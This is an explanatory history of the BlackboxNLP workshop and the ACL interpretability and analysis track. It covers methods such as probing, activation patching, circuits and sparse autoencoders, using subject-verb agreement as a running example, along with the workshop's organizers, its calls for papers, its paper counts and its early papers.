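# BlackboxNLP and the Interpretability and Analysis Track at ACL Conferences

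## Workshops, tracks and the methods of interpretability research

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on how neural language models work inside. It has met since 2018 alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and no programmer writes the rules it follows. Researchers therefore have to test the model or examine its internals to learn why it produced one word rather than another. This work is called interpretability, or analysis. The main ACL conferences have also had a track for it since 2020.

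Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) wrote *Tutorial Proposal*, a plan for a newcomers' course, when the field was young. They named probing classifiers, behavioural test suites and interactive visualization as the main lines of work, and complained that the field had no common framework.

### Conference, track and workshop

The main ACL conferences (chiefly ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) take papers from every part of the field. Authors submit their papers to a common pool at ACL Rolling Review, a central reviewing service. At least three anonymous reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair summarizes their reports in a meta-review. Authors can then revise and resubmit the paper, or "commit" the reviewed paper to a conference or workshop, whose own program committee decides whether to accept it.

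In this system, a track, or area, is a label that authors pick from a list of about thirty. The service uses it to find suitable reviewers. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, senior area chairs supervise the reviewing in each area but make no recommendation on acceptance. The label for interpretability papers, "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", covers much more than the insides of models. Its keywords in ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) include probing, feature attribution, the faithfulness of explanations, robustness, adversarial attacks and topic modeling. The list omits circuits and mechanistic interpretability, though it isn't presented as complete. A paper on how a model handles grammar could equally go to the area for linguistic theories, so the number of papers in the track is only a rough estimate of the number of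 interpretability papers.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, usually lasting about a day. Its organizers propose it, and co-chairs assign it to a host conference, as ACL's *Call for workshop proposals for the 2027 conference cycle* sets out. The organizers write the workshop's call for papers and choose its program. BlackboxNLP (2022) described its purpose as an "interdisciplinary meetup" for people who draw on machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, and it presented most accepted work as posters.

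A main-conference paper generally counts for more in a researcher's career than a workshop paper. Reflecting this ranking, ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to judge every paper as if for the ACL conference, and adds that a paper with low scores may still suit a more specialized venue. Some workshop papers will have been sent to a workshop after receiving low scores. But *The Future of Reviewing in the ACL Community*, a discussion document from 2022, notes that authors often write for one particular workshop. The printed proceedings do not show which papers were written for the workshop and which were first submitted elsewhere.

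Authors submitting to BlackboxNLP also choose between an archival paper and an extended abstract. According to the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026), an archival paper has up to eight pages, goes through double-blind review and appears in the ACL Anthology, the society's online library. After that the authors cannot publish it elsewhere. An extended abstract has two pages, does not appear in the proceedings, and may describe unfinished work or a paper that has already appeared at another venue. An archival paper gives authors a citable publication at once. An abstract lets them submit the work to a main conference later, since ACL Rolling Review refuses papers that overlap heavily with published ones. Authors can also use an abstract to present a finished conference paper to specialists. The proceedings therefore contain only part of what people presented at the workshop, and perhaps not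 the strongest part.

### One sentence, several methods

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) brought a test of subject-verb agreement from linguistics to neural networks. For example, a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and must supply the next word. English requires "are" because the subject is "keys", but a crude rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" would give "is" because "cabinet" is singular. Linzen and colleagues called a misleading noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor.

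**A behavioural test** uses only the model's output, such as whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The results depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Linzen and his co-authors trained an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It erred on 6.78 per cent of Wikipedia sentences overall but did worse than chance on the hardest sentences with attractors. They estimated that about 95 per cent of ordinary cases can be solved from the sequence of nouns alone.

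Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They paired "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" and counted a success only if the model got the verb right for both, so a model that always preferred singular verbs would score zero. Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, passed on 94.8 per cent of pairs. This result indicates that the model's output depends on whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences of this kind, but it doesn't explain how the model does this.

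**A probe** goes inside. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, records its internal state at some word (a long list of numbers, also called activations), labels each record "singular" or "plural", and trains a small classifier to recover the label. A linear probe computes

P(plural) = σ(θ · r + b),

where r is the internal state, θ a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained such probes on an LSTM. On sentences where the model had chosen the right verb, the probe for the upper layer's memory cell was 91 per cent accurate on average. Where the model had chosen wrongly the figure was 65 per cent, against 50 for guessing. So the number of the subject can be read from that part of the model, and less well when the model errs.

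This does not show that the model uses the information. A state that preserves which word is in the input also preserves whether that word is plural, so a classifier trained to detect the difference will detect it even if no later part of the network uses it. A powerful classifier may also learn the distinction itself. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates a "functional" encoding, which the model relies on, from a "spurious" one that only the probe uses. A property must be extractable for the model to use it, but the model does not necessarily use every extractable property.

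To find out which kind they had, Lasri and colleagues removed what the probe had found. Each internal state r became

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ,

which deletes the direction the probe reads. They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and went on until no linear probe could recover the number. Then they let the model finish its task. If its preference for the right verb collapses, the encoding was functional. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, they found good evidence of a linear encoding that the model does use, with separate versions for nouns and for verbs.

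A causal intervention changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. It can correct wrong conclusions drawn from probes, which test whether information can be read from a state. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe read the count very well from some late states that no longer affected the answer. It also reports that some middle-layer states could flip the answer, although probes recovered little from them.

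**Attention and saliency maps** are quicker to make. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that move information from earlier words to later ones. An attention map shows how heavily a head weights each earlier word. For our sentence, it might show one head putting most of its weight on "keys" at the position where the verb is due. That makes the head a plausible candidate for handling agreement, but the map doesn't show what information the head moved or whether the rest of the network used it. A saliency map instead scores the input words, often by estimating how much the output would change if a word's representation changed very slightly. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) applied a similar kind of attribution to agreement, with "The keys on the table" among its examples. A high score for "keys" would support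 the claim that the output is sensitive to that word, but it would not identify the parts of the network that produce this sensitivity.

**Activation patching** tests a suspect directly. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", stores the internal states, and runs the first sentence again with one state replaced by its counterpart from the second. Everything else proceeds as usual. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect as

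IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x),

where m is the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other, x the sentence, a the original state and a′ the replacement.

In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found an average gap of 3.48 in favour of the verb that fitted the sentence. Swapping in the other subject moved the gap to −3.48, a swing of 6.96. Patching a single attention head in layer 13 moved it to −1.25, a swing of 4.73, or 68 per cent of the full swing. They also replaced the head's output with its average over many sentences, which erases the information without putting a false value in its place, and the gap fell from 3.48 to 1.15. Together, these results show that the head's output affects the choice of verb on sentences like these, and by how much. Patching alone does not show what the head's signal means, and the information may also travel by other routes. At least one other head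 carries a weaker signal.

**A circuit** extends this from one part to a set of parts that together produce most of the behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by holding everything outside it at average values and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, a share that Marks and colleagues call faithfulness. Yao and colleagues instead patched and averaged the circuit itself, because "everything outside" is hard to define. Their circuit has one attention head and 18 neurons (single units of the network). Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the number signal, the head moves it to where the verb is due, and the other eight neurons affect the choice between "is" and "are". Averaging out the circuit removed 78 per cent of the gap, and patching it produced 83 per cent of the full swing. The result held for relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences, but not for templates with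 an added adverb.

This comes about as close to explaining a mechanism as any of these methods does. But it covers only one task, in English, in the final state of one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked some neurons by hand. They also found that the model had mastered agreement early in training using two different heads, and only later came to depend mainly on the one in layer 13. A behavioural test would have missed this change almost entirely.

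**A sparse autoencoder** deals with a different difficulty, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a very large stock:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Here each vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ is its strength (mostly zero), b is a constant and ε is whatever the rewriting fails to capture. For our sentence, we would hope to find a feature that is active on plural subjects. Its activity is a correlation, much like a probe's success, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that features a person can interpret need not matter to the model's task. So researchers patch or delete features as they would any other state. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses prompts with a changed subject, which call for a different verb, and adds a useful control in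 the form of prompts where only the distracting noun changes and the verb should stay the same.

Marks and colleagues built circuits for agreement out of such features in a very small model. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, since a single error term can hold a lot of information, and the model's performance dropped sharply when they removed the error terms from its main pathway. Later work by Arora and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, found neuron circuits that were just as sparse.

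### Two communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish two groups of researchers who study language models in these ways. One group, the NLP interpretability community, came to the subject through the ACL conferences and their literature. From about 2016, its members published studies of linguistic structure in neural models, at first mainly LSTMs, and BlackboxNLP developed to serve this community.

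The mechanistic interpretability community formed around Circuits, a series of posts about image models that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. Several of those researchers later extended the work to language models at Anthropic. Many other people joined the community from AI safety groups.

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, regardless of method. Both helped organize BlackboxNLP in 2022, so they write as members of the NLP interpretability community. Sorting by method could misplace a workshop paper that uses activation patching, because it may come from someone who has long attended ACL conferences. Giulianelli and colleagues were already using their probes in 2018 to alter a model's internal states and improve its choice of verbs.

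Two separate questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether papers at the workshop and in the track shifted after 2022 from reading information out of models to intervening on them and tracing circuits. The second is whether the two communities met at these venues as authors, readers and colleagues, or only came to use the same methods.

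## The official record: how the workshop and the track were founded and grew

BlackboxNLP began with a call for papers on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, on 17 May 2018 (Linzen, 2018, *Calls*). The workshop was to take place that autumn at EMNLP in Brussels. Its organizers were Tal Linzen, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University. They argued that neural networks had made language systems more accurate, but usually harder to understand. They wanted to bring together researchers who were "attempting to peek inside the neural network black box".

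Their call listed seven topics. Three were about borrowing analysis techniques from neuroscience, methods devised for the small neural networks of the 1990s, and insights from image models. The other four were testing networks on carefully chosen inputs, testing them on simplified or formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules), decoding information from their internal states, and changing their design to make them easier to interpret.

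Authors had eight weeks to submit, and the 45 reviewers, most of them academics, had three weeks to review the papers. In the preface to the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) counted 76 submissions and thanked the reviewers for coping with more than anyone had expected. In their later report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) gave 75, and added that more than 600 people attending EMNLP had signed up for the workshop, though the number who came may have been different. The report also puts the workshop in October, but the proceedings are better evidence and give 1 November. The original call had left both 31 October and 1 November open.

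The program had three invited talks, eight shorter talks and 47 posters. Yoav Goldberg spoke on recurrent networks (which include LSTMs), Graham Neubig on models that learn hidden linguistic structure, and Leila Wehbe on how brains and artificial networks represent language.

### Who ran it and who spoke

The workshop has been part of EMNLP every year except 2019, when it was held at ACL in Florence (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The ninth edition is scheduled for 28 October 2026 in Budapest.

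| Year | Organizers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi | Yoav Goldberg, Graham Neubig, Leila Wehbe |
| 2019 | Linzen, Chrupała, Belinkov, Hupkes | Arianna Bisazza, Michael Bonner |
| 2020 | Belinkov, Hupkes and others | — |
| 2021 | Belinkov, Hupkes and others | — |
| 2022 | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe | Lena Voita, Catherine Olsson, David Bau |
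| 2023 | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi | Zhijing Jin, Antoine Bosselut |
| 2024 | Belinkov, Chen, Jumelet, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller | Jack Merullo, Himabindu Lakkaraju |
| 2025 | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti | Quanshi Zhang, Verna Dankers |
| 2026 | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Feldhus, Mohebbi, Mueller, Sarti, Tutek | — |

A dash marks missing names. For 2026, the organizers had yet to announce their speakers when they published the call.

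None of the three founders was on the organizing team by 2022. The workshop has drawn many of its leaders from its own authors and reviewers. Yonatan Belinkov, a reviewer for the first workshop, has helped to organize every edition since 2019, and at least six other later organizers (Hupkes, Bastings, Saphra, Hao, Jumelet and Tutek) had presented work in Brussels. Most organizers worked at universities, with a few at Google, Facebook or the Allen Institute for AI. In the years with full lists, no organizer gave Anthropic, OpenAI or an AI safety group as an employer. Amazon sponsored the first edition. Google, Microsoft and Facebook paid for student travel in 2019, and Google and Apple were sponsors in 2024.

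The workshop invited speakers from several fields. The February 2019 notice, ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2019* (2019), listed Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research and Arianna Bisazza, who works on multilingual models. In the final program (BlackboxNLP, 2019), the second speaker was instead Michael Bonner, who studies how the human visual system processes scenes. The 2022 organizers invited Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Anthropic and lead author of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a paper on mechanistic interpretability. According to BlackboxNLP, the other two speakers that year were Lena Voita, who had analyzed how translation models learn, and David Bau, who spoke about changing a model's behavior by editing its weights directly. The 2023 program ended with a panel on mechanistic interpretability (BlackboxNLP, 2023).

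These invitations are the first sign in the official record of contact with the mechanistic interpretability community, but the speakers for 2020 and 2021 are missing, so contact may have begun earlier. The invitations are evidence of the organizers' interest, but not that the speakers' colleagues also submitted papers or came back the following year.

### What authors could submit

The two formats, archival paper and extended abstract, have hardly changed since 2018, but changes to the rules for them affect what the proceedings contain.

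In 2018 the organizers called the abstracts non-archival but printed them in the proceedings, after the full papers. From 2019 they posted abstracts on the workshop's website instead.

The 2018 and 2019 calls also required published work submitted as an abstract to come from a venue outside NLP. This restriction was gone by 2022, when ACL's *BlackBoxNLP Workshop at EMNLP 2022* (2022) invited abstracts of work published or forthcoming at any other venue in 2021 or 2022. The change made papers from the main conference's IA track eligible.

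The workshop's organizers allowed dual submission (sending the same paper to two venues at once) for archival papers in 2019, banned it in 2022 and allowed it again in 2023. They still allow it in 2026, but authors whose paper enters the workshop's proceedings must withdraw it from the other venue.

In 2026 authors could submit directly by 17 July or commit a paper with reviews from ACL Rolling Review by 28 August.

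### Changes in the call for papers

The stated purpose changed once, between 2019 and 2022. The first two calls centred on what representations and computations a network learns. By 2022 the organizers were also asking how to define and measure the properties an interpretable model should have, how to build models with those properties, and what analysis can reveal about a model's inductive biases (the tendencies that lead it to learn one rule rather than another from the same data). The 2026 wording is almost identical to the 2022 wording.

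The organizers have named the same four source disciplines since 2018, from machine learning to neuroscience, and AI safety has not joined them.

The topic list changed much more, growing from seven entries in 2018 to 11 in 2019, 12 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. The 2019 additions were explanations of individual predictions, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), open-source tools, and the question of how researchers know that an analysis is valid. That question has stayed on the list in some form ever since.

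The organizers named mechanistic interpretability in the preface of BlackboxNLP (2024) and described it as "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models". The topic may be a year older, since part of the same phrase appears in ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2023* (2023). In the preface of BlackboxNLP (2025), the organizers added steering model outputs and the reasoning processes and failures of large language models. In 2026 they also asked for ways to turn interpretability findings into practical solutions.

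Adversarial examples were on the lists for 2019 and 2023 but were dropped from those for 2024 to 2026. The entry on carefully chosen inputs, which had described behavioural tests such as the one for subject-verb agreement, was also gone by 2024. Another entry kept its opening, but the 2018 organizers wanted to scale up methods from the 1990s, while their successors wanted to scale up methods for large language models.

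BlackboxNLP never dropped probing from its calls. The 2026 call still has an entry for testing whether information can be decoded from internal states, along with entries for formal languages, interpretable designs and techniques from neuroscience. The organizers therefore added mechanistic interpretability to the existing program without replacing what was there. All the lists are explicitly open-ended, so authors could still submit behavioural studies after 2024, and the disappearance of the entry for them is weak evidence that they stopped.

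### How large it became

The ACL Anthology's page for the workshop, *BlackboxNLP*, lists the number of items in each volume from 2019 to 2025. These numbers are slightly higher than the number of papers because the Anthology counts the front matter (title pages, preface and program) as an item. For 2019 it lists 29 items, but the volume edited by Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues (2019), *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP*, has 28 papers. The contents pages for 2024 and 2025 also show one fewer paper than the number of items listed.

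The workshop's own page does not list the first workshop. The Anthology files its proceedings, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018), *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, under EMNLP, so a paper count based on the workshop's page leaves out the founding year.

| Year | Host and date | Items listed | Archival papers | Accepted abstracts | All submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
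| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels, 1 November | not listed | 33 | 23 | 76 |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence, 1 August | 29 | 28 | — | — |
| 2020 | EMNLP | 33 | 32 (inferred) | — | — |
| 2021 | EMNLP | 44 | 43 (inferred) | — | — |
| 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi and online, 8 December | 38 | 37 | — | — |
| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore, 7 December | 30 | 29 | — | — |
| 2024 | EMNLP, Miami, 15 November | 36 | 35 | 18 | 91 |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou, 9 November | 33 | 32 | 26 | 99 |
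| 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest, due 28 October | not yet published | — | — | — |

A dash marks a missing figure. The values for 2020 and 2021 are based on the assumption that the Anthology counted front matter in those years as it did in the others. The BlackboxNLP website (2025) gives the date of the 2025 workshop as 10 November, while the proceedings give 9 November. The 32 papers from that year are 28 regular papers, three competition entries and the organizers' report on the competition.

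The workshop's proceedings have not grown. They were largest in 2021, with about 43 papers, and the 28 regular papers of 2025 only match the total for 2019. Submissions rose from 76 in 2018 to 91 in 2024 and 99 in 2025, an increase of 30 per cent in seven years, which is modest for this field. ACL's *2019Q1 Reports* (2019) recorded more than 2,700 valid submissions to the 2019 ACL conference, 75 per cent more than in 2018. A proper comparison would need yearly totals for EMNLP, the workshop's usual host, which are missing here.

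The volume counts reflect both how much work people submitted and how much the organizers could accept. Because the counts can't separate the two, they don't necessarily show that interest in interpretability lagged behind the rest of NLP. A workshop has one day and a limited number of reviewers, and its organizers may have kept the program to a size they could manage. After 2020, authors also had more places to send interpretability work, including the IA track.

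The 56 papers and abstracts in the 2018 volume made up 74 per cent of that year's submissions. The workshop accepted about 58 per cent of submissions in both 2024 (53 of 91) and 2025 (57 of 99). These rates are only a rough guide to selectivity because they combine eight-page papers with two-page abstracts, for which the organizers did not publish separate totals. If every rejected submission was a full paper, the workshop accepted 62 per cent of full papers in 2018, 48 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent of regular papers in 2025. These figures are lower limits for archival papers, and the true rates were higher if any abstracts were rejected. The fall in the lower limit may mean the workshop became more selective, but a change in the mix of submissions could also explain it.

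The 2025 workshop accepted 26 abstracts and 28 regular papers, so almost half of the accepted work outside the competition has no paper in the proceedings. The 2024 program also included interpretability papers from Findings of EMNLP, a series for papers that the conference publishes outside its main program. Attendance is harder to establish because there are no official sign-up figures after 2018, when 600 people signed up.

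### The track, and what remained for the workshop

The IA track began in 2020, two years after the first workshop, and its name has varied between conferences. Its official record is much thinner than the workshop's. No explanation from the ACL 2020 program chairs of why they created the track could be found, nor any record of an earlier area that covered the same ground. The workshop's unexpectedly large first edition may have helped persuade them that the subject needed an area, but this is a guess based on the dates.

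Official figures for the track's submissions and acceptances at ACL and EMNLP from 2024 to 2026 are also missing. The growth figures for 2020 to 2023 come from researchers who counted the papers themselves. Official sources therefore don't show how many interpretability papers the main conferences now publish for each one at BlackboxNLP, or whether the track is more selective than the workshop.

The workshop's largest proceedings volume appeared in 2021, the track's second year. Later volumes were smaller, but all were at least as large as the volume for 2019, the year before the track began. This suggests that the track did not simply take over the workshop's role.

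Part of the explanation may be that the workshop invites submissions a main conference rarely accepts, including unfinished work, already published work and opinion pieces. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* appeared in the 2024 proceedings, and the organizers gave it one of that year's few talks.

The newest additions support replication. In 2026 the organizers opened a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability results and test them more strictly. They argued that such work is valuable but hard to publish. In a companion event, the Reproducibility Challenge announced by BlackboxNLP (2026), participants take a published paper and try one or more of four things: compare its method with stronger alternatives, remove parts of the method to see which ones matter, repeat the test on other models or tasks, or measure success differently. Negative results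 are welcome.

The organizers worried most that probes, feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if an explanation of what it knows seems plausible, that plausibility must come from the method or the data. Running the same analysis on a trained and an untrained network shows how much of the result depends on training.

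These calls and counts don't show what the papers found or who used them. The 2024 total of 35 includes both *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, and a paper on whether personality tests work on language models, each counted once. The 2018 count of 33 archival papers omits GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that became one of the standard benchmarks in NLP, because it appeared in the first volume as a three-page extended abstract.

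## What the workshop published from 2018 to 2021

After the first workshop, Alishahi and colleagues reviewed its papers and named four dominant themes. Researchers had manipulated the inputs of neural networks, decoded information from their internal states, designed networks that are easier to explain, and tested networks on simplified or formal languages. All four themes were topics in the call for papers, so they partly reflect what the organizers asked for. The call's other three topics, on borrowing methods from elsewhere, did not become dominant themes.

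### The four themes of 2018

Researchers can study a model by changing its inputs, without looking inside it. In the 2018 volume, edited by Linzen and colleagues, Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about a text. When they replaced the main verb of a question with its opposite, the system gave the same answer in over 90 per cent of cases. They blamed the system's training data.

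Other input studies came from linguistics. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues used sentences like "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", in which "devoured" has no object after it because "what" already fills that role. The language models they tested learned to predict such gaps and learned some of the rules about where they cannot occur.

The organizers' main example of the decoding theme was the study of subject-verb agreement by Giulianelli and colleagues, described below. The technique had no settled name yet. Alishahi and colleagues found it called "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding" in the literature.

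Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne built a translation model that outputs a series of operations, some of which reorder words, so a reader can see which source word led to which translated word. It could outperform an ordinary system when translating Japanese and Portuguese into English, and for Spanish it came within 0.5 points of that system on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

Hao, Merrill and colleagues gave networks a stack, a memory that releases the most recently stored item first, which suits nested structures such as clauses within clauses. Simple networks used the stack as expected, but more complex ones, such as LSTMs, often treated it as unstructured memory and found approximate solutions. An interpretable component therefore explains little about a network that can do the task without using the component properly.

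Researchers who worked on formal languages had the advantage of knowing the correct rule exactly. Sennhauser and Berwick trained LSTMs to predict closing brackets in strings with two types of bracket, where each bracket must close the one opened most recently. They concluded that the LSTMs had learned only an approximation of the rule, because the networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data. Alishahi and colleagues warned that a network that learns an artificial language may still fail on a natural one, where the sentences that would reveal the right rule can be rare.

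### The first best paper

Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for a study that combined probing with an intervention. They took an LSTM that Gulordava and others had trained and ran it on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. They recorded five kinds of internal signal from each of its two layers and trained a probe on each signal to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural.

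They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested each one at all the others. Probes for the words between subject and verb worked well on one another's data, but probes for the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The LSTM therefore seems to represent number in at least two ways, one at the subject and another that carries the information through the sentence.

In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. After the misleading noun, their accuracy fell below chance. The paper interpreted this as the LSTM losing the subject's number, but its state could instead have carried the number of the misleading noun.

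Since the trouble began at the subject, they intervened there. They stopped the LSTM after it had read the subject, let the probe predict the verb's number, and measured the error E of that prediction against the correct answer. They then moved the internal state r a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

r′ = r − η ∂E/∂r,

with a step size η of 0.5. The LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual, starting from r′.

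One example is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Before the intervention, the LSTM scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". Afterwards it scored "suggests" clearly higher, mainly because the score for "suggest" fell. Scores for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

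The paper calls the first gain a very large effect, but the test had only 41 natural sentences, so these percentages correspond to 32 and 35 correct answers. The 369 nonsense sentences, nine for each natural one, are better evidence, and on those the gain was 18 correct answers.

The intervention could not repair a model in ordinary use, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer. But it is stronger evidence about the LSTM than a probe's accuracy. If the probe had picked up something that the network does not use, changing it should not have affected the verb. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have strengthened the argument.

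A network can also contain the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers (2018) trained a network to restore missing word endings in Basque. Even when it predicted the wrong ending, its internal state largely contained the information needed for the right one, so the fault probably lies in how the network uses that information. However, the probes that detected the information had two hidden layers, unlike a linear probe, and could have computed some of it themselves.

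### Probing a network that has learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training tasks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs of similar design on the same kind of text, each to predict the next word, translate into German, predict a neighbouring sentence, or reproduce the input. They then used probes to try to recover each word's part of speech (45 labels) and a finer category describing how the word combines with others (1,327 labels).

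Language models did best. One trained on a million sentences in both reading directions gave better results than translation models trained on five million.

They also probed an LSTM with random weights. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, this untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 points on the finer categories.

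Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random states still preserved which words were nearby, so a probe with enough examples could memorize combinations of words and their labels. To test this, they cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent. The best language model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer categories, while the untrained network fell below every trained one and below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent label. They also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and these worked better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

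A high score on its own is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. Alishahi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their report, and warned that the probe itself might be doing the learning.

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, describe the procedure and use it. The researcher trains a second probe on the same internal states but with random labels. No network can have learned these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing. The useful quantity is the difference:

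selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe that memorizes well scores high on both tasks, so its selectivity is low. With two labels, guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy on the control task, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points. Hewitt and Liang found that small linear probes were highly selective.

Another approach considers a probe's complexity, meaning its size or the number of labelled examples it needs. If a small probe can learn a property from a few examples, the network has probably made that property easy to read. Zhang and Bowman's test with 1 per cent of the data is a simple version of this idea. It is hard to decide how simple a probe should be, because a very simple one will miss information that the network stores in a complicated form and may still use.

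Both remedies address the worry that the probe does the learning, but neither shows that the model uses what the probe finds. To show that, researchers have to remove the information, as Lasri and colleagues later did, or alter it, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done in 2018. However, removing the direction that a probe reads may also remove other information stored along it.

### Attention heads in BERT

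By 2019 many researchers had moved from LSTMs to BERT. At that year's workshop, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) tested whether BERT's attention heads track grammatical relations. The paper used a kind of grammar in which each word depends on one other word, as "The" depends on "keys" in "The keys are old".

"What Does BERT Look At?" studied a version of BERT with 144 attention heads. It took the word to which each head gave the most weight as that head's prediction, without any further training. It then compared the best head for each grammatical relation with the best rule based on position alone, such as "always pick the next word".

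| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best position rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads match one relation closely, but no head covers grammar as a whole. One head linked verb particles (like "up" in "give up") to their verbs with 99.1 per cent accuracy, 7.7 points above the 91.4 per cent that a position rule reached. Choosing the best of 144 heads also favours the heads somewhat, though luck could not plausibly explain a lead of more than 40 points over a position rule.

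To measure what the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all the attention weights plus some information about the words. It found the right governing word 77 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when the attention came from a BERT with mostly random weights, and 58 per cent for a probe that used only the words and the distances between them. Unlike in Zhang and Bowman's tagging tests, the untrained network did badly, so the result depends on what BERT had learned.

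None of these results shows that BERT needs those heads. Jain and Wallace had argued in 2019 that attention often fails to explain a model's predictions, since substantially changing the attention weights often leaves the output the same. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what the model had learned, whether or not it used that information in a particular decision.

"What Does BERT Look At?" (2019) also gives some reason for caution about attention, since it found that a large attention weight can have very little influence. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates pieces of text, but by the paper's estimate, changing the attention to that marker would hardly affect the output. The paper's proposed explanation is that a head attends to the marker when the head's usual function doesn't apply.

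The argument continued at the next workshop, where Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods were available (in Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues, eds., 2020, *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks*).

### From probing BERT to exchanging its states

At least eight papers in the 2020 volume have BERT in their titles. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues studied how BERT's internal states change during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues used probes to examine how fine-tuning affects linguistic knowledge. Such work continued in 2021, when Apidianaki and Garí Soler probed BERT for the properties of nouns, and Kunz and Kuhlmann tested probes on harder examples than those used to train them (both papers are listed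 in *BlackboxNLP 2021* and dblp's *4th BlackboxNLP@EMNLP 2021*).

The 2020 volume also includes a paper by Geiger and colleagues, which is especially useful here because they applied a behavioural test, probes with control tasks, and interventions to a single BERT model.

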